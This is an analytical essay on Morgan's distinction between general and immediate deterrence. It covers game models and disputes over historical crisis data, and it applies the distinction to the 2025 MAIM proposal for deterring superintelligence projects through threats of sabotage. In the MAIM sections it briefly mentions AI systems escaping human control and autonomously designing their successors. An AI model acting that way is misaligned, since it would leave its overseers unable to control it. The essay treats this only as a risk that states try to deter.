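# Patrick Morgan's general and immediate deterrence, applied to AI

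## Morgan's distinction between standing threats and crisis threats, 1977 to 2003

Deterrence is the use of a threat to persuade an opponent not to act. In 1977 the American political scientist Patrick Morgan divided it into two kinds. General deterrence is a standing threat, backed by maintained forces, that keeps an opponent from seriously planning an attack. Immediate deterrence is a threat a state makes to stop a particular opponent already seriously considering an attack. Scholars of war have used the division ever since, nearly always for armies and nuclear weapons. It is now also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because proposals published since 2025 would have states deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to disable them. The chances of such a threat working depend heavily on whether it can stand permanently or begins only once somebody has spotted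 a project.

### How a threat deters

Theorists call the state that might act against the existing situation the challenger, and the state that threatens a response the defender. In *Deterrence theory*, a survey of the field, Quackenbush (2010) gives the usual view that the defender must convince the challenger that it has an effective military capability, could impose unacceptable costs, and would carry out its threat if attacked.

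Suppose the challenger would gain B if the defender gave way and lose C if the defender carried out its threat, both compared with not challenging. Let p be the challenger's estimate of the probability that the defender will carry out the threat. The expected value of challenging is then (1 − p)B − pC, which is negative when p is greater than B/(B + C), so the challenger holds back. If the gain is 10 and the loss 40, the challenger is deterred when p is above 20%. If the loss is only 10, p has to be above 50%.

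The probability p is the threat's credibility, and C concerns its capability. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, the game theorist Frank Zagare defines a capable threat narrowly, as one that would leave the challenger worse off if carried out than if the challenger had never acted. Where C is zero or less, credibility doesn't help, because the challenger would rather act and take the punishment. B deserves as much attention as p and C, because a state that is content with things as they are has no B, and nobody needs to deter it.

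Two neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with all this. Compellence means using threats to make an opponent do something or stop what it is already doing. Theorists generally think it harder than deterrence, since a state that gives in to compellence has to reverse course in full view, while a deterred state merely carries on as before and can deny that it ever had other plans. Extended deterrence means deterring an attack on a third state rather than on oneself. The American promise to fight for Western Europe during the Cold War is the standard example, and its weak point was always credibility, because keeping the promise would have put American cities at risk for the sake of European ones. (Criminologists also speak of "general" deterrence, but they contrast it with "specific" deterrence, and mean the effect of punishment on the public at large as against its effect on the offender.)

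### What Morgan wrote

Morgan introduced his terms in *Deterrence: A Conceptual Analysis*. In immediate deterrence, one opponent is seriously considering an attack and the other threatens retaliation to prevent it. In general deterrence, opponents keep up armed forces to manage their relations when no attack is in prospect. Later writers mostly cite the 1983 second edition; Quackenbush, for instance, cites page 30.

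The reason for the distinction is that the older theory typically described a crisis, in which a leader considering an attack weighs gains and losses in the face of a specific threat. Most rivals spend most years without a crisis, but they still pay for armies, issue warnings and sign alliances to prevent one. A theory of crises need not hold for those years. In a crisis, the defender knows whom it is threatening and over what, and it has days or weeks to be convincing. A standing threat has to deter opponents who may not have formed a plan yet, from acts the defender may not have thought of.

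Morgan gave a fuller definition a quarter of a century later. Morgan, in *General deterrence*, a chapter of the 2003 book *Deterrence Now*, sets three conditions:

- relations are such that at least one side would consider attacking if a suitable occasion arose;
- the other side maintains forces and warns that it would respond with force;
- the would-be attacker never gets past preliminary consideration, and the reason is the threat.

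The chapter also mentions a second use for a strong general deterrent, which is to make a state harder to bully because it looks "too tough to be pushed around".

The 2003 definition is more demanding than the short one of 1977. The earlier one describes opponents who have forces but are not about to attack, and an observer could check most of that from outside. The later one adds a motive (somebody would attack if the occasion arose) and a cause (the threat is why they do not). It is the better definition, since without the motive and the cause there is no deterrence, only two armed states at peace. It is also much harder to apply, because both are facts about another government's deliberations.

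This may partly explain why the concept remained underdeveloped for so long. Morgan called general deterrence complicated, ambiguous and hard to analyse, and noted that scholars widely mentioned it but rarely developed it. The chapter cites Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, political scientists known for statistical studies of crises, who called it "among the most important and least systematically studied phenomena of international politics". "I am partly to blame," Morgan added, since he had intended years before to say more about it and never did. Morgan (2003) argued that general deterrence deserved more attention than immediate deterrence in the years ahead.

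### Cuba, 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis shows how general deterrence gives way to immediate deterrence. In the spring of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to place nuclear missiles in Cuba secretly, and he went ahead even though the United States had a far larger nuclear arsenal and overwhelming conventional strength in the Caribbean. General deterrence had failed months before anyone in Washington knew it. In September President John F. Kennedy warned publicly that offensive missiles in Cuba would raise the gravest issues, but the shipments were already under way.

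An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on October 14, and from then on the United States faced a specific action by a specific opponent. On October 22 Kennedy announced a naval blockade and declared that the United States would treat any missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, and retaliate in full. That threat was immediate deterrence, as was the implied threat to Soviet ships that might try to run the blockade. The demand that Khrushchev remove the missiles was compellence, which was harder to achieve. Khrushchev agreed on October 28, after Kennedy had offered publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

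Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) state that when a crisis erupts, general deterrence has failed, and the parties must now use their actions to convince the adversary to back down. A crisis therefore counts as a failure even if no shots are fired. Similarly, in *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) call a deterrence relationship stable only when the existing situation is likely to survive, and unstable when either a war or a crisis is possible. However, general deterrence seems to fail with respect to a particular act, and seldom for all acts at once. In October 1962, the American threat had failed to prevent missiles in Cuba, but the threat against a Soviet attack on the United States itself remained in place, with whatever effect it had had before.

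### The Unilateral Deterrence Game

Zagare and D. Marc Kilgour turned the sequence into a formal model, the Unilateral Deterrence Game. It is "unilateral" because only the challenger wants to change anything. The game has up to three moves.

At node 1 the challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it doesn't, the status quo continues and general deterrence has succeeded. If it does, general deterrence has failed, and the defender must choose at node 2 between conceding, which ends the game, and resisting. If the defender resists, the challenger chooses at node 3 between backing down, which means immediate deterrence has succeeded, and holding firm, which leads to conflict.

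One solves the game backwards, starting with the last choice. Suppose the challenger ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as the defender conceding, the status quo, conflict, and backing down. The defender ranks them as the status quo, the challenger backing down, conflict, and conceding. At node 3 the challenger will hold firm, because it prefers conflict to backing down. The defender can see that resisting will lead to conflict, but it will still resist because it prefers conflict to conceding. The challenger can foresee this, and it makes no demand because it prefers the status quo to conflict.

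If the last two items in the defender's order are swapped and nothing else changes, the defender would rather concede than fight. The challenger would still hold firm at node 3, so the defender gives in at node 2. Knowing this, the challenger makes its demand and gets everything it wanted. Whether the result is undisturbed peace or capitulation therefore depends on one preference, which nobody can observe directly.

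The table gives these two versions and two more. It assumes throughout that each side knows the other's preferences.

| What the players prefer | Node 3: challenger would | Node 2: defender would | Node 1: challenger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer conflict to giving way | hold firm | resist | makes no demand | status quo |
| Only the challenger prefers conflict to giving way | hold firm | concede | makes a demand | defender concedes |
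| Neither prefers conflict to giving way | back down | resist | makes no demand | status quo |
| Both prefer conflict to giving way, and the challenger also prefers it to the status quo | hold firm | resist | makes a demand | conflict |

In the third row, surprisingly, deterrence works even though the defender's threat is not credible in Zagare and Kilgour's sense (a threat that would be rational to carry out). The defender would rather concede than fight, but the challenger is no more willing to fight. In the last row, the threat is credible but would not hurt the challenger enough to deter it. Zagare concludes that capability is necessary for deterrence and that credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient. He criticizes older theorists for looking almost entirely at the defender's threat when the challenger's willingness to fight could matter just as much.

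The challenger never backs down at node 3 in any of the table's four versions, because a challenger that knew it would back down, and knew that the defender would resist, would do better not to make a demand. So if both sides were fully informed, immediate deterrence would never have the chance to succeed. A crisis can end in retreat, as the Cuban missile crisis did, only if someone was unsure or mistaken about the other side. Zagare and Kilgour allow for this in a second version of the game, where each player has only beliefs about what the other prefers. Credibility is then a probability in the opponent's mind, as it was in the arithmetic above. A challenger may make a demand as a gamble, meet resistance it had thought unlikely, and withdraw.

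Morgan would probably not have been satisfied with any of this. His 2003 book doubts that deterrence theory needs to assume rational leaders at all, because leaders in a crisis are short of time and information and subject to emotion. He calls rationality "an inconsistent guide to how deterrence turns out". Quackenbush replies that Morgan has the wrong kind of rationality in mind, since the models assume only that an actor picks the outcome it prefers, however hastily or angrily it formed that preference. This answers the objection logically, but the argument then depends entirely on knowing the actor's preferences, and Quackenbush concedes that showing whether any given action is rational is immensely difficult, if not impossible.

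### A success that leaves no trace

The same difficulty is greatest for general deterrence, because nothing happens when it works or when the supposed challenger never wanted anything. Quackenbush points out that both cases have the same outcome in the game. If the challenger prefers the status quo even to a free concession, the only rational result is the status quo, and this "is not really 'successful deterrence'". Zagare quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's remark that theories based on the balance of power cannot explain why the United States has not conquered Canada at some point in the past hundred years. Hardly anyone would attribute the long peace on that border to deterrence by the Canadian army.

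The end of the Cold War was close to a natural experiment. The nuclear arsenals shrank but remained enormous, and Morgan (2003) observes in *Deterrence Now* that the great powers still began to act, in many ways, as if the weapons did not exist. They could still harm each other, but their wish to challenge one another had faded. Because relations changed so much while the threats remained, a count of warheads or divisions is poor evidence of how much they deter. The threats may still have deterred attacks earlier, when the wish to challenge was stronger. Showing this would require records of a government considering an attack and dropping the idea early because of the threat, and an idea dropped at that stage may never have been written down.

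Crises are far easier to study than standing threats because they have dates, demands and documents, so researchers who wanted to test deterrence started there. But in the cases they collected, a standing threat had already failed. As Beardsley and Wilkenfeld note, a challenger that escalates has already taken the defender's visible strengths into account. James Fearon used this selection effect to reinterpret much of the evidence.

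## Tests of the distinction on historical crises, 1984 to 2011

Most of the argument has been about one set of crises. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, Huth and Russett (1984) examined 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which a challenger openly threatened another state, called the protégé, and a defender openly threatened the challenger in return. Every case involved extended deterrence, because the defender was protecting another state, and immediate deterrence, because the challenger had already made a threat.

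Morgan had also required that the challenger hold back mainly because of the threat. Huth and Russett admitted that nobody can prove this definitively, but they were satisfied that it was largely true of the successes they counted. Because they included only cases with an open threat, they left out some important failures, such as the North Korean attack of 1950. The United States had made no such threat on South Korea's behalf beforehand, so the attack was a failure only of whatever general deterrence existed in Korea.

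Close economic and political ties between defender and protégé were associated with successful deterrence, as was a local military balance in the defender's favour. The overall strategic balance, the defender's nuclear weapons and its firmness in earlier crises were not. This was awkward for a Cold War policy that relied on large arsenals and a reputation for standing firm. More surprisingly, a formal alliance did not make success more likely, and if anything was associated with failure. But when deterrence failed, an alliance was one of only two factors associated with the defender going to war (the other was the protégé's military value). Defenders seemed to be honouring alliances that had not deterred challengers.

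### The dispute over what to count

By 1988 Huth and Russett had revised the collection to 58 cases from 1885 to 1983, and they scored 34 of them (59%) as successes. Lebow and Stein (1990) re-examined the cases in *Deterrence*. They accepted only 10 as genuine attempts at extended immediate deterrence and counted at most two of those as successes.

The two pairs of scholars agreed on the definition but disagreed about the evidence needed to apply it. Huth and Russett looked at behaviour, such as public statements and troop movements. Lebow and Stein objected that governments move troops for many reasons, and they wanted evidence that the challenger seriously intended to attack and the defender to resist. They dropped the 1911 Moroccan crisis because in their view Germany never seriously considered attacking France, and Iraq's 1961 threat to Kuwait because it was probably a bluff. They reclassified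 other cases as compellence, including the 1906 crisis in which Turkish troops were already at Taba in the Sinai and Britain made them leave.

Even when scholars agreed that a crisis was a case of deterrence, it could be hard to say whether deterrence had succeeded. At Munich in 1938, Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia but did not do so that autumn, partly because Britain and France might have fought. He also got the Sudetenland. Huth and Russett called this a failure. Lebow and Stein first called it a partial success and then changed their minds, though Fearon (2002) points out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that they did not change their account of what happened. Deterrence worked for the time being if the act to be prevented was an attack, but it failed if the act was the seizure of territory by threat.

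Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, rejected nearly all of this. For a number of the cases no documents on the challenger's intentions are available, they replied, and Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for interpreting the documents that do exist. They also reported that their statistical models had classified 78% of cases correctly in 1984 and 84% in 1988. (Guessing "success" every time would have been right in 59% of the later set.)

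Their best objection was to the decision to keep only serious challengers. That decision suited Lebow and Stein's interest in how leaders with strong motives misjudge risks, but it is a poor way to measure how often threats work, because it excludes the challengers a threat could most easily stop. But including bluffs means counting some cases as successes when nobody was going to attack. Neither success rate is much use without knowing what kinds of states get into crises.

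### Why credible threats can have a bad record

Fearon built his answer on this last point. A leader who makes a public threat, for example by mobilizing troops, and then backs down usually looks worse at home than one who never made a demand. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. Because of it, a state unwilling to fight over an issue will make a demand only if it thinks the defender will probably give way, so the states that make demands despite expecting resistance are mostly those prepared to fight.

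The defender can work this out too. A bluff is unlikely to work against a challenger that expected resistance, so a defender that threatens one probably means it. The threat is credible but usually fails, because the challenger took it into account before starting. A challenger that expected no resistance is more likely to be looking for an easy gain. The defender then has some reason to bluff, so its threat is less credible, but it is more likely to work.

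This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the choices that produce a crisis also influence how it ends. In Fearon's account, a more credible threat should still help within a given crisis. The relationship reverses only in comparisons across crises, because defenders with credible threats tend to face more determined opponents.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 potential challengers. Eighty are opportunists, who gain 3 if unopposed, lose 7 if they back down and lose 20 if they fight, so they back down when the defender resists. The other 20 are determined. They gain 8 if unopposed, lose 7 if they back down and lose 2 if they fight, so they fight when the defender resists. If p is the chance of resistance they all expect, a challenge is worth 3(1 − p) − 7p to an opportunist and 8(1 − p) − 2p to a determined state. Opportunists therefore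 challenge only if p is below 0.3, and determined states only if it is below 0.8. Suppose the defender in fact answers every challenge with a threat.

| Expected chance of resistance | Value of challenging: opportunist | Value of challenging: determined state | Who challenges | Challenges stopped by crisis threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1 | +6 | all 100 | 80 of 100 |
| 0.5 | −2 | +3 | the 20 determined states | 0 of 20 |
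| 0.9 | −6 | −1 | nobody | no crises |

The defender in the second row is better off than the defender in the first. It has 80 fewer crises and no more fights, since the same 20 states fight in both rows. But a researcher who collected only crises would conclude that the first defender was very good at deterrence and the second hopeless. The third defender does best of all but adds no cases to the data. The assumption that the defender always resists affects the totals but not the rates. If the first defender resisted only a fifth of the challenges, as expected, its threats would still stop 80% of those it resisted. Real states do not divide neatly into two types, so the success rate would normally fall more gradually.

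Fearon's argument could explain the low success rate in Lebow and Stein's recount. They kept the cases in which both sides seemed to mean what they threatened, and his argument predicts that deterrence will fail in those cases. Lebow and Stein's own explanation was that leaders with strong reasons to challenge ignore warnings or react violently to them. Both explanations predict a low success rate, so the recount cannot settle which is right.

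### July 1914 and Venezuela, 1903

Fearon also looks for the effect in particular crises. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary, with German backing, sent Serbia an ultimatum after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The Austrians were almost certain that Serbia would fight rather than submit. Serbia's mobilization was entirely credible, but it changed nothing because Vienna had expected it.

The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was less sure about Russia. His assistant's diary suggests that he thought it about as likely to intervene as not. When Russia began to mobilize, German leaders soon believed that it would fight, and Bethmann turned to making sure it got the blame. German leaders thought Britain the least likely to join in, but the British threat seems to have come closest to working. They discounted several hints from London, but on the night of July 29 a clearer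 warning arrived from the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, and Bethmann twice cabled Vienna urging restraint. By then it was too late, and Berlin went on hoping for British neutrality until Britain declared war on August 4.

Eleven years earlier, Germany had sent gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts. The American secretary of state had told Berlin that the United States would not oppose force as long as nobody took territory, and German diplomats expected no trouble. But President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings. Historians still argue about whether he delivered an ultimatum, and he probably would not have gone to war with Germany over Venezuelan debts. Germany still agreed to arbitration. It had entered the dispute expecting little risk, whereas in 1914 it accepted a serious risk of war with Russia from the start.

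These cases fit the argument well, perhaps because Fearon chose them to illustrate it. He calls the 1914 evidence supportive rather than decisive because part of it depends on what an earlier British warning would have achieved. The historian Marc Trachtenberg attributes Bethmann's brief change of course mainly to news of Russia's partial mobilization. If he is right, the contrast between the Russian and British threats largely disappears.

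### The 58 cases again

Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, had already tested the idea statistically on Huth and Russett's later collection. His main step was to separate what a challenger could see before a crisis from what it learned during one. Signs visible beforehand that the defender is likely to fight should discourage challenges, so they should be associated with deterrence failing in the crises that happen anyway. Signs of commitment that appear only during the crisis should be associated with deterrence succeeding.

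The evidence on new information was fairly clear. Huth had found in 1988 that threats worked better when the defender matched the challenger's military moves without exceeding them, and when its diplomacy was firm but flexible. A challenger learns about both only after making its demand.

Fearon used four measures of the defender's interest in the protégé to represent information available beforehand. An alliance and geographical closeness both predicted that the defender would fight, and both were associated with the failure of crisis threats. Heavy arms supplies predicted that the defender would not fight, and were associated with success. The theory requires these reversals, and they would explain the odd result about alliances from 1984. Trade did not fit the theory, because it predicted that the defender would fight and also, once Fearon controlled for other factors, that its threat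 would succeed.

This support is modest because the simple correlations with success were all between -0.2 and 0.2, and if the signs were random, at least three of the four would reverse nearly a third of the time. The alliance result is stronger because it remained statistically significant after controlling for other factors, but so did the anomalous trade result.

Nuclear weapons are a better example. After 1945, crisis threats succeeded in 12 of 15 cases when the defender had nuclear weapons and in 2 of 9 when it did not. But Fearon found at most two crises, Berlin in 1948 and the Taiwanese-held islands of Quemoy and Matsu in 1954–55, where a nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger. The difference in success rates came mostly from what the crises were about. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders bordered the state it was protecting, compared with five of the nine others. Challengers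 mostly left the vital interests of nuclear powers alone and probed distant places where the defender might not care, so they were easier to turn back. On this reading, nuclear weapons deterred challengers mostly before any crisis began.

Differences in power show a similar pattern. Threats by major powers against minor ones succeeded in 18 of 20 cases, compared with 16 of the other 38. The minor powers probably knew how strong their opponents were before each crisis, and picked issues on which they thought the major power might give way. It is hard to believe that they kept overlooking that strength until a crisis had started.

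Fearon also questioned Huth's 1988 finding that threats were more likely to fail when the defender had bullied the same challenger, or given in to it, in their previous crisis. He could not show that these histories differed in their effect, but having had a previous crisis at all did matter. Threats failed in only 2 of the 18 cases without one, and in about half of the rest. A state that comes back for a second confrontation already knows that the defender may resist.

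### Later tests

Danilovic (2001), in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, revisited the coding problem. She tightened the criteria for identifying a deterrent threat, assembled new cases from 1895 to 1985, and added compromise as an outcome between success and failure, a category that fits crises like Munich. The balance of power was strongly associated only with compromise, so a scheme limited to success or failure evidently misses a good deal of what happens in crises. She also found alliances a more reliable predictor of behaviour than earlier work had suggested.

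Signorino and Tarar's *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (2006) reanalyzed the same 58 cases with a different statistical method. Standard methods estimate the challenger's decision as if it did not depend on what the defender was likely to do next. Signorino and Tarar's statistical model is a small game in which the challenger decides whether to attack based on how likely the defender is to fight, and they estimated both sides' preferences together. They found that nuclear weapons, alliances, arms supplies, trade and the long-term military balance all affected whether deterrence succeeded, contrary to Huth's 1988 results.

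They also found that strengthening a weak defender can make war more likely. They calculated the probabilities for a hypothetical non-nuclear defender without an alliance, varying mainly the balance of forces. With half the challenger's forces, the defender almost always gives way, and the chance of war is 2%. With three-quarters, the defender will nearly always fight but the challenger still attacks, and the chance of war is 96%. With a 25% advantage, the defender deters the attack 76% of the time, and the chance of war falls to 24%. War is thus most likely when the defender's threat is credible but not yet painful enough to deter.

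The model classified 93% of outcomes correctly, but with about 20 coefficients and 58 cases a close fit is not very impressive. Two border disputes between the Soviet Union and Japan give firmer evidence. In 1937 Soviet troops seized islands in the Amur River, Japan matched their local forces, and the Soviet troops left. In 1938 Soviet troops occupied a disputed hill, Japan sent half as many troops as they had, and the two sides fought. Little else in the data differed between the two disputes, and the model predicted both outcomes correctly when Signorino and Tarar estimated it without those cases. However, making troops leave islands they already hold looks more like compellence than deterrence, so the old dispute over categories applies here too.

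Signorino and Tarar left out the challenger's first decision, whether to make a threat, because no suitable data existed. They accept that selection effects may therefore have influenced their results, especially the finding that challengers were more willing to fight when the protégé had an alliance with the defender.

Far fewer people have tested general deterrence, which concerns that first decision. Huth and Russett (1993), in *General Deterrence between Enduring Rivals*, studied pairs of long-standing rivals since 1945 to see when a challenger started a militarized dispute, one involving the threat, display or use of force. They compared rational deterrence theory with a broader model of why rational states start conflicts and with a psychological model based on attitudes to risk and misperception. The study found some support for hypotheses from all three and did not establish any one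 as the best.

Studying rivals was sensible, because one old enemy quite possibly did want to attack the other. But it also brings back a form of selection bias. Scholars usually identify enduring rivals by how many disputes they have had, so a pair whose standing threats had worked from the beginning would never qualify.

Quackenbush tested a wider set of cases in a 2010 article and the book *Understanding General Deterrence* (2011). He examined pairs of states with a realistic opportunity to fight, whether or not they had a history of disputes, and compared what happened with the predictions of Zagare and Kilgour's games. The outcomes generally supported the theory. This is the most direct of these tests because it includes years without a crisis, which collections of crises leave out. But the result depends on the accuracy of Quackenbush's estimates of what each government wanted, which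 he had to infer from outside indicators.

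## The 2025 proposal to deter AI projects by threat of sabotage: constant or triggered?

The best-known attempt to apply deterrence to AI development is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025. It proposes that states deter each other's bids for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper is concerned with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The threats are meant to deter what it calls destabilizing AI projects, which rivals believe could give one state dominance or escape human control.

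### What MAIM consists of

The argument starts with a state watching a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may become strong enough to dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone, including the rival's own people. The watching state therefore has reason to stop the project without first working out which will happen. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that no state could rely on a rival's promise of peaceful use, and that even allies would have reason to fear a loss of control.

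Fearon doubts the first half of this. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that even very capable AI is unlikely to give a state high confidence in a disarming first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, a state that falls behind has less to fear. But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, thinks leaders' beliefs about AI will matter more for deterrence than the technology's real effects. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to strike in a crisis.

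The argument for MAIM mainly supports a high p, the threat's credibility, because it gives the defender a strong reason to carry out very dangerous sabotage. But it also implies a large B, the value of the prize to the state pursuing it. If the prize is important enough to justify sabotaging a nuclear power, that state will probably accept some risk to get it.

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the "default regime" because they think states already have the motive and the means to disable such projects without a treaty. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to hide underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. The original paper predicts that states will be prepared to sabotage each other and gives advice on making this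 less dangerous, but it does not advocate attacks.

For the predicted sabotage to deter, the threat has to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows about it and knows that the other does too. A state that doesn't know it would lose its project to sabotage will go ahead anyway.

The threatened responses form an escalation ladder. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), lists its rungs as covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks, and broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI.) The lower rungs deter by denial, because they would make the project likely to fail, while the top rung deters by punishment, because it would leave the state running the project worse off even if the project succeeded.

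Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to keep the standoff stable by explaining their escalation ladders to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States would also distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI, build data centres away from cities, avoid hardening them in ways that look like a drastic escalation, and accept inspections. The standoff only needs to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

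### Standing threat, warning and sabotage

The paper's deterrence chapter does not use Morgan's terms, so dividing its proposal by them is an interpretation and may not match what was intended. MAIM seems to combine three situations that Morgan's distinction would separate.

| Situation | What it involves | What starts it | In Morgan's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing threat | The ability to sabotage, common knowledge of it, and red lines announced in advance | No particular project | General deterrence |
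| Warning | A threat addressed to one project | Signs that the project is nearing a red line | Immediate deterrence |
| Sabotage | An attack on the project, covert or open | A belief that the project has crossed the line or will not stop | Preventive action, after deterrence has failed |

Some descriptions of MAIM fit one of the last two rows, and some fit the other. According to the paper's abstract, a bid for dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals". In a summary by the Center for AI Safety, the response is "the threat of preventive sabotage". The difference matters because a state that goes straight from detecting a project to sabotaging it never attempts immediate deterrence, since it gives the other side no chance to back down.

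Hendrycks and Khoja describe both procedures. They write that rivals disrupt any project they perceive as an imminent threat, which leaves little room for a warning. But they also want states to escalate gradually to show their growing discomfort, and they suggest that states can use early escalations to tell a rival it has crossed a line. A small act of sabotage would then belong in two rows of the table, as preventive action against the work it disrupts and as a warning about later work.

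Sabotage can only work as a warning if the victim realizes that somebody did it, and why. Covert sabotage that passes for an equipment fault slows the project but warns nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to a related objection that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter no matter who is behind it. That seems right for the standing threat but less convincing for a warning, because a government can hardly satisfy a demand without knowing what it is or who is making it.

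They also call MAIM "preemption", which Mueller distinguishes from prevention. In his usage, a preemptive attack is meant to strike before an adversary who is about to strike, while a preventive one is meant to bring on a fight sooner rather than later. Sabotaging a project months from completion looks more like prevention, unless one accepts Hendrycks and Khoja's view that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself be an act of war. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal, but a merely preventive one usually is not.

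Their main comparison is with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also mention the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, Allied sabotage of the Nazi nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. All of these cases belong in the bottom row. They make the threat more credible because they are good evidence that states will sabotage a rival's dangerous technology, but in each case no threat had persuaded the target to stop beforehand. This doesn't prove that such threats fail, because of the selection effect. A state that dropped its plans early would have left no sabotage to record.

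### What is constant and what is triggered

A red line is an act that a defender says in advance it will respond to. Such a threat has both a constant part and a triggered part. The commitment holds every day, whether or not anybody is close to crossing the line, but the defender responds only when it observes the act. NATO's members, for example, have promised since 1949 to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and they have invoked the promise once, after September 11, 2001.

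Morgan's distinction depends instead on how far the challenger has got. Constant measures often go with general deterrence, and triggered ones with immediate deterrence, but not always. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both sides carried on at a slower pace. The sabotage was more or less constant, but it wasn't general deterrence because it deterred neither side.

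MAIM also needs two triggers, which are easy to confuse. The first is a sign that a particular project is approaching the line, which turns the standing threat into a warning to that project. The second is a sign that the project has crossed the line, which leads to sabotage. Immediate deterrence can work only in the time between the two.

Hendrycks and his co-authors give the example of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and design their own successors. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, while Abecassis thinks it could move too fast for anyone to respond. If the line is the start of a recursion, a warning has to come before then, when the project may look like ordinary AI research. If the time for a warning is very short, deterrence would depend almost entirely on the standing threat.

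### Attacks and growing projects

Morgan's theory concerns attacks, which usually have a recognizable beginning, whereas AI projects grow gradually. Abecassis points out that a new model built to write software will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended it. A state could approach a red line in steps that are each too small to justify a response, possibly without having decided to cross it.

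This makes it hard to say whether general deterrence, which should stop a challenger before it plans seriously, is working now. As with Munich, the answer depends on which act is to be deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If the act is planning one, general deterrence has either failed or never existed, but if the act is running one, deterrence could still succeed.

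The planners are also mostly companies, whereas Morgan wrote about governments. A Chinese threat might frighten an American company directly, since the company owns the data centres. But if the company carries on, the US government has to be willing and able to stop it. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might doubt that the US government could control AI that an American company had developed.

A demand to halt work already under way is compellence, which is harder than deterrence. One reason is that retreating in public is embarrassing. Another is economic, and an invented example can show it.

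Suppose a project costs 20 in total and would be worth 100 to the state if it succeeded. Let q be the probability that rivals sabotage it successfully, and ignore any punishment beyond the loss of the project. Before work begins, the project's expected value is 100(1 − q) − 20, which is negative if q is above 80%. Once the state has spent 16, only the remaining 4 matters to the decision. The expected value of continuing is then 100(1 − q) − 4, so the threat deters the state only if q is above 96%.

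So a threat of sabotage that would have prevented the project at the start may be too weak to stop it near the end, even though the defender has not changed. The difference would be smaller if sabotage would also wreck equipment the state could use for other things. But a state that has come this far despite a well-known threat is probably one of the more determined ones.

A late threat is still deterrence, rather than compellence, if it warns a project against a step the project hasn't yet taken, such as beginning the next training run or handing research over to AI systems. Defenders would therefore do better to attach their threats to distinct future steps than to demand that a project stop.

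### Each state in both roles

Abecassis observes that MAIM makes the United States and China each both deterrer and deterred. This was also true of nuclear deterrence, but there each side threatened a nuclear attack to prevent one. Under MAIM, each side threatens sabotage to prevent an AI project. A state building advanced AI will regard the sabotage as an attack and want to deter that too.

Mueller's chapter is about this second task and groups the options into protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival so it feels less need to attack. Protection is mostly unconditional and has to be paid for up front. Retaliation is conditional and cheaper to prepare, but has the usual credibility problem.

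The MAIM threat against a state weakens as that state gets better at protecting its projects or threatening retaliation. Mueller thinks American and Chinese military forces may already do much to discourage large open attacks on AI infrastructure, but are less likely to deter attacks that are subtle, limited or hard to trace. States could therefore most plausibly use the lower rungs of the ladder, which are also the ones that better security would remove. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on threatening ballistic attacks, which they consider dangerously unstable.

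MAIM avoids this only if governments accept that their own projects will remain vulnerable and their progress will slow along with their rival's. Mueller doubts that it would be easy to make American AI vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because the industry is large, has many redundant parts and belongs to several private companies.

It is also unclear how much there is to deter now. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing might prefer to let the Americans get there first and then copy them. Sabotage would then be counterproductive, and espionage much more useful. If so, American threats have little to do with China's lack of a crash programme, and the fact that China has not attacked American data centres is not evidence of successful deterrence.

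### The Threat of Sabotage regime and the enforced treaty

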